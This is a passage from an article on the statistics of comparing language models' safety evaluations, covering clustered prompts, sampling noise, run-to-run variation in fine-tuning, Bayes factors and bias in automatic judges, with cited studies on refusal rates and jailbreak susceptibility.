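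These ratios are for the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, similarity within a template matters only if it affects the change between the two models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, gave four models the same 120 prompts five times each. When it compares groups of prompts, it treats the 2,400 answers as equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. It makes no such correction when it compares models, because using the same prompts for every model improves precision.

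Leaving out the correction is safe only if fine-tuning affects all the templates in much the same way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models, but its statistical model has the same weakness. It gives each group of questions an effect that is identical for every language model, so the effect cancels when two models are compared. For the developer's 1,000 templates, it would give a z of about 1.98 instead of 0.81. The statistical model needs an extra term that lets fine-tuning affect each template differently. Miller's formula avoids this problem because it uses the differences directly. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements Miller's formula.

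Tests on real users' prompts may need less correction. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for repeated prompts made almost no difference to comparisons on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, because users rarely submit the same prompt. But this check groups only identical prompts, so it would miss correlation between different wordings of the same request.

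The effective sample size also depends on what the developer measures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found in one experiment that 1,000 rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer who tests several behaviours on the same prompts should therefore calculate the clustered standard error separately for each behaviour.

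### Random answers and random questions

Even with unrelated prompts, repeating the test would give a different result if the models sample their answers at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses the total variance of a comparison as the sum of two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the other model might have done better on a different sample of questions.

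Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. Adding new questions reduces both.

Wang measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models, and prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500 (500 maths problems), the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from random answers. For two coding models trained from the same starting point, the ratio was about a sixth. Averaging over repeated answers to each question can therefore make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a significant result in a paired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

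Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging repeated answers to each question. On one coding benchmark, data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. Miller explains that a lower temperature can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which this averaging can't remove.

Suppose that four-fifths of the variance in the invented example is prediction noise. If each model answered every prompt ten times, the standard error would fall from 0.071 to 0.037 points, and more repetition could not bring it below 0.032. Ten answers per prompt would give the developer a million answers from each model, but treating them as answers to a million different prompts would give a standard error of 0.022, which is too small. With one answer per prompt, McNemar's test already allows for both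 kinds of noise, because random answers cause some of the flips it counts.

Wang's measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, shows that refusals can also be quite random. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five sampling seeds. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always give the same answer, the label changed for 5% to 12% of the requests. Some of those changes came from the labelling rather than the answers.

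Safety reports don't always make clear what they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't report how many of these were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

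The developer also has to decide whether to treat the prompts as a sample from a wider population. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the population estimate, so a difference between two models can be significant on the fixed set but not on the population. The developer needs the population accuracy because future customers will send new prompts.

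### One tuned model or a kind of fine-tuning

So far, the question has been whether one tuned model refuses more often than its original. Both models have fixed weights, so enough independent prompts can answer it. Researchers more often want to know whether this kind of fine-tuning makes models refuse more, which is a question about every model the procedure could have produced. Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

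Testing a single tuned model on more prompts can't show how much the results of training vary from run to run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and describes it as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It advises researchers to summarise each independent run with one number and calculate their statistics from those numbers. In language-model research, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts the training run as its unit of replication and treats several measurements of one run as repeated measurements of the same thing.

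Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the training seed matters for safety. They fine-tuned two chat models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each set-up. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters, trained for four passes through the same data, scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

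Random sampling of answers probably explains only part of that gap. With 440 prompts, it would give each score a standard error of at most two points, so the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by less than five points. The nine-point gap was the largest in the study, though, so other set-ups varied less. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every set-up, and the differences between seeds don't cast doubt on that. They matter more for questions about smaller effects, such as whether a higher temperature makes a tuned model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers who trained only one Llama model could have reached a different conclusion about temperature, depending on the seed.

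Other experiments confirm that training seeds matter:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed and found that the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling.
- Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether training on insecure code makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and another three with only one.
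- Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, significant differences between them were more common than chance would explain, but on another they were less common.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also repeated pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They gave the same safety training to 150 small models, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. Which prompts got past the safety training depended much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset. But for the overall failure rate, the dataset accounted for about 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although all three figures are very uncertain. A result that holds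 across many fine-tuning runs of one original model may therefore not hold for another.

### How training runs limit the Bayes factor

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between training runs from the error of measuring each run on a limited test set. A larger test set reduces only the measurement error. For the refusal example, their formula becomes

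SE = √((σ² + SE₁²)/R),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true net change between runs, SE₁ is the standard error from the prompts for a single run, and R is the number of runs. The formula assumes that each run gets its own sample of prompts. If all the runs share the same prompts, part of the prompt error is common to them and doesn't average out.

Suppose the net change varies between fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run and 100,000 prompts, the standard error is √(1² + 0.071²), or about 1.003 points, and no number of prompts could bring it below one point. The estimated rise of 0.14 points has a z of 0.14 and a p-value of 0.89. This rise may still be good evidence that this tuned model differs from its original, but it is almost no evidence that this kind of fine-tuning raises refusals.

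One point is a plausible figure for this developer, whose 20 earlier customer-service models had a standard deviation of about 0.77 points. That spread includes variation from both seeds and training data, and the developer can't separate the two without repeating some runs.

The limit on the standard error also limits the Bayes factor, because the ratio of tau to the standard error can now grow only if the developer trains more models. The table gives the lowest possible standard error for each number of runs, with a tau of 5 points and z fixed at 1.96:

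| Training runs | Lowest SE | Estimate at z = 1.96 | Highest BF01 | Posterior probability of "no change", from even odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 point | 1.96 points | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.45 points | 0.88 points | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.22 points | 0.44 points | 3.3 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.10 points | 0.20 points | 7.3 | 88% |
| 670 | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 19 | 95% |

A just-significant result from one training run can't favour "no change", and one from five runs can favour it by at most 1.7 to 1. The contrast Lindley described, a p-value of 0.05 with a 95% posterior probability of no change, would take about 670 runs. Few developers will train that many models to answer one question, so the paradox is rarely a practical concern for claims about a kind of fine-tuning.

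The same limit rules out the original claim of significance. A rise of 0.14 points would need about 200 runs to reach a z of 1.96. The table also slightly overstates the evidence from small experiments because it assumes that the developer knows the standard deviation between runs. If they have to estimate it from five runs, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors, and only an average change of at least about 1.2 points would be significant.

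Showing equivalence also takes repeated runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison had failed to show equivalence at a margin of ±0.01, and they calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were equally good. In the refusal example, it would take about 35 runs to show that this kind of fine-tuning changes the average refusal rate by less than half a point, assuming the true average change is zero.

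For a fixed number of answers, spreading them over several fine-tuning runs gives a much more precise estimate than testing one model thoroughly. Five tuned models with 20,000 prompts each would give a standard error of about 0.45 points, compared with 1.0 for one model with 100,000 prompts, but the developer would have to train four more models.

### Errors that affect every prompt

Neither more prompts nor more training runs can correct a scoring error that affects one model more than the other. Suppose the judge, the language model that labels the answers, sometimes mistakes compliance for refusal. If it did this equally often for both models, the mistakes would make a real change look slightly smaller but would not create a false one. But if fine-tuning has taught the model to apologise before helping, the judge may mislabel more of the tuned model's answers. If it mislabels 1.00% of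 the original model's compliant answers and 1.16% of the tuned model's, this alone produces the whole 0.14-point rise.

A larger sample makes the false conclusion more convincing. With a million prompts, the same bias would give a z of about 6.3. With a tau of 5 points, the Bayes factor would be more than a million to one in favour of a change, so a Bayesian analysis would not prevent the error. A fixed scoring rule can cause the same error. For example, a rule that looks for "I can't help with that" would miss refusals that the tuned model phrases as "That's outside what I can assist with".

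Labelling the answers in random order doesn't solve this problem, because the judge reacts to each answer's style. Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve it either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgments of one item as correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

An automatic judge can still cause false positives when it agrees well with people, although researchers often cite such agreement to defend its use. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), significance tests on unadjusted judge scores gave too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". High agreement shows that a judge makes few mistakes, but not that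 its mistakes are equally common for both models. Less random error can also make a small bias easier to mistake for a real change.

Arawjo recommends having people label a random subset of the answers, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result. This works well for large changes but less well for small ones. If people labelled both models' answers to 1,000 of the developer's prompts, the correction would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, three times the size of the change.

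The paired design allows a more efficient check, in which people read both answers only for the flips, without knowing which model wrote which. In the example of the apologetic model, about 1,900 of the 5,000 flips would be labelling mistakes, while only about 35 real flips would be hidden among the 95,000 prompts on which the models seem to agree. The check could therefore find almost all the mistakes that matter.
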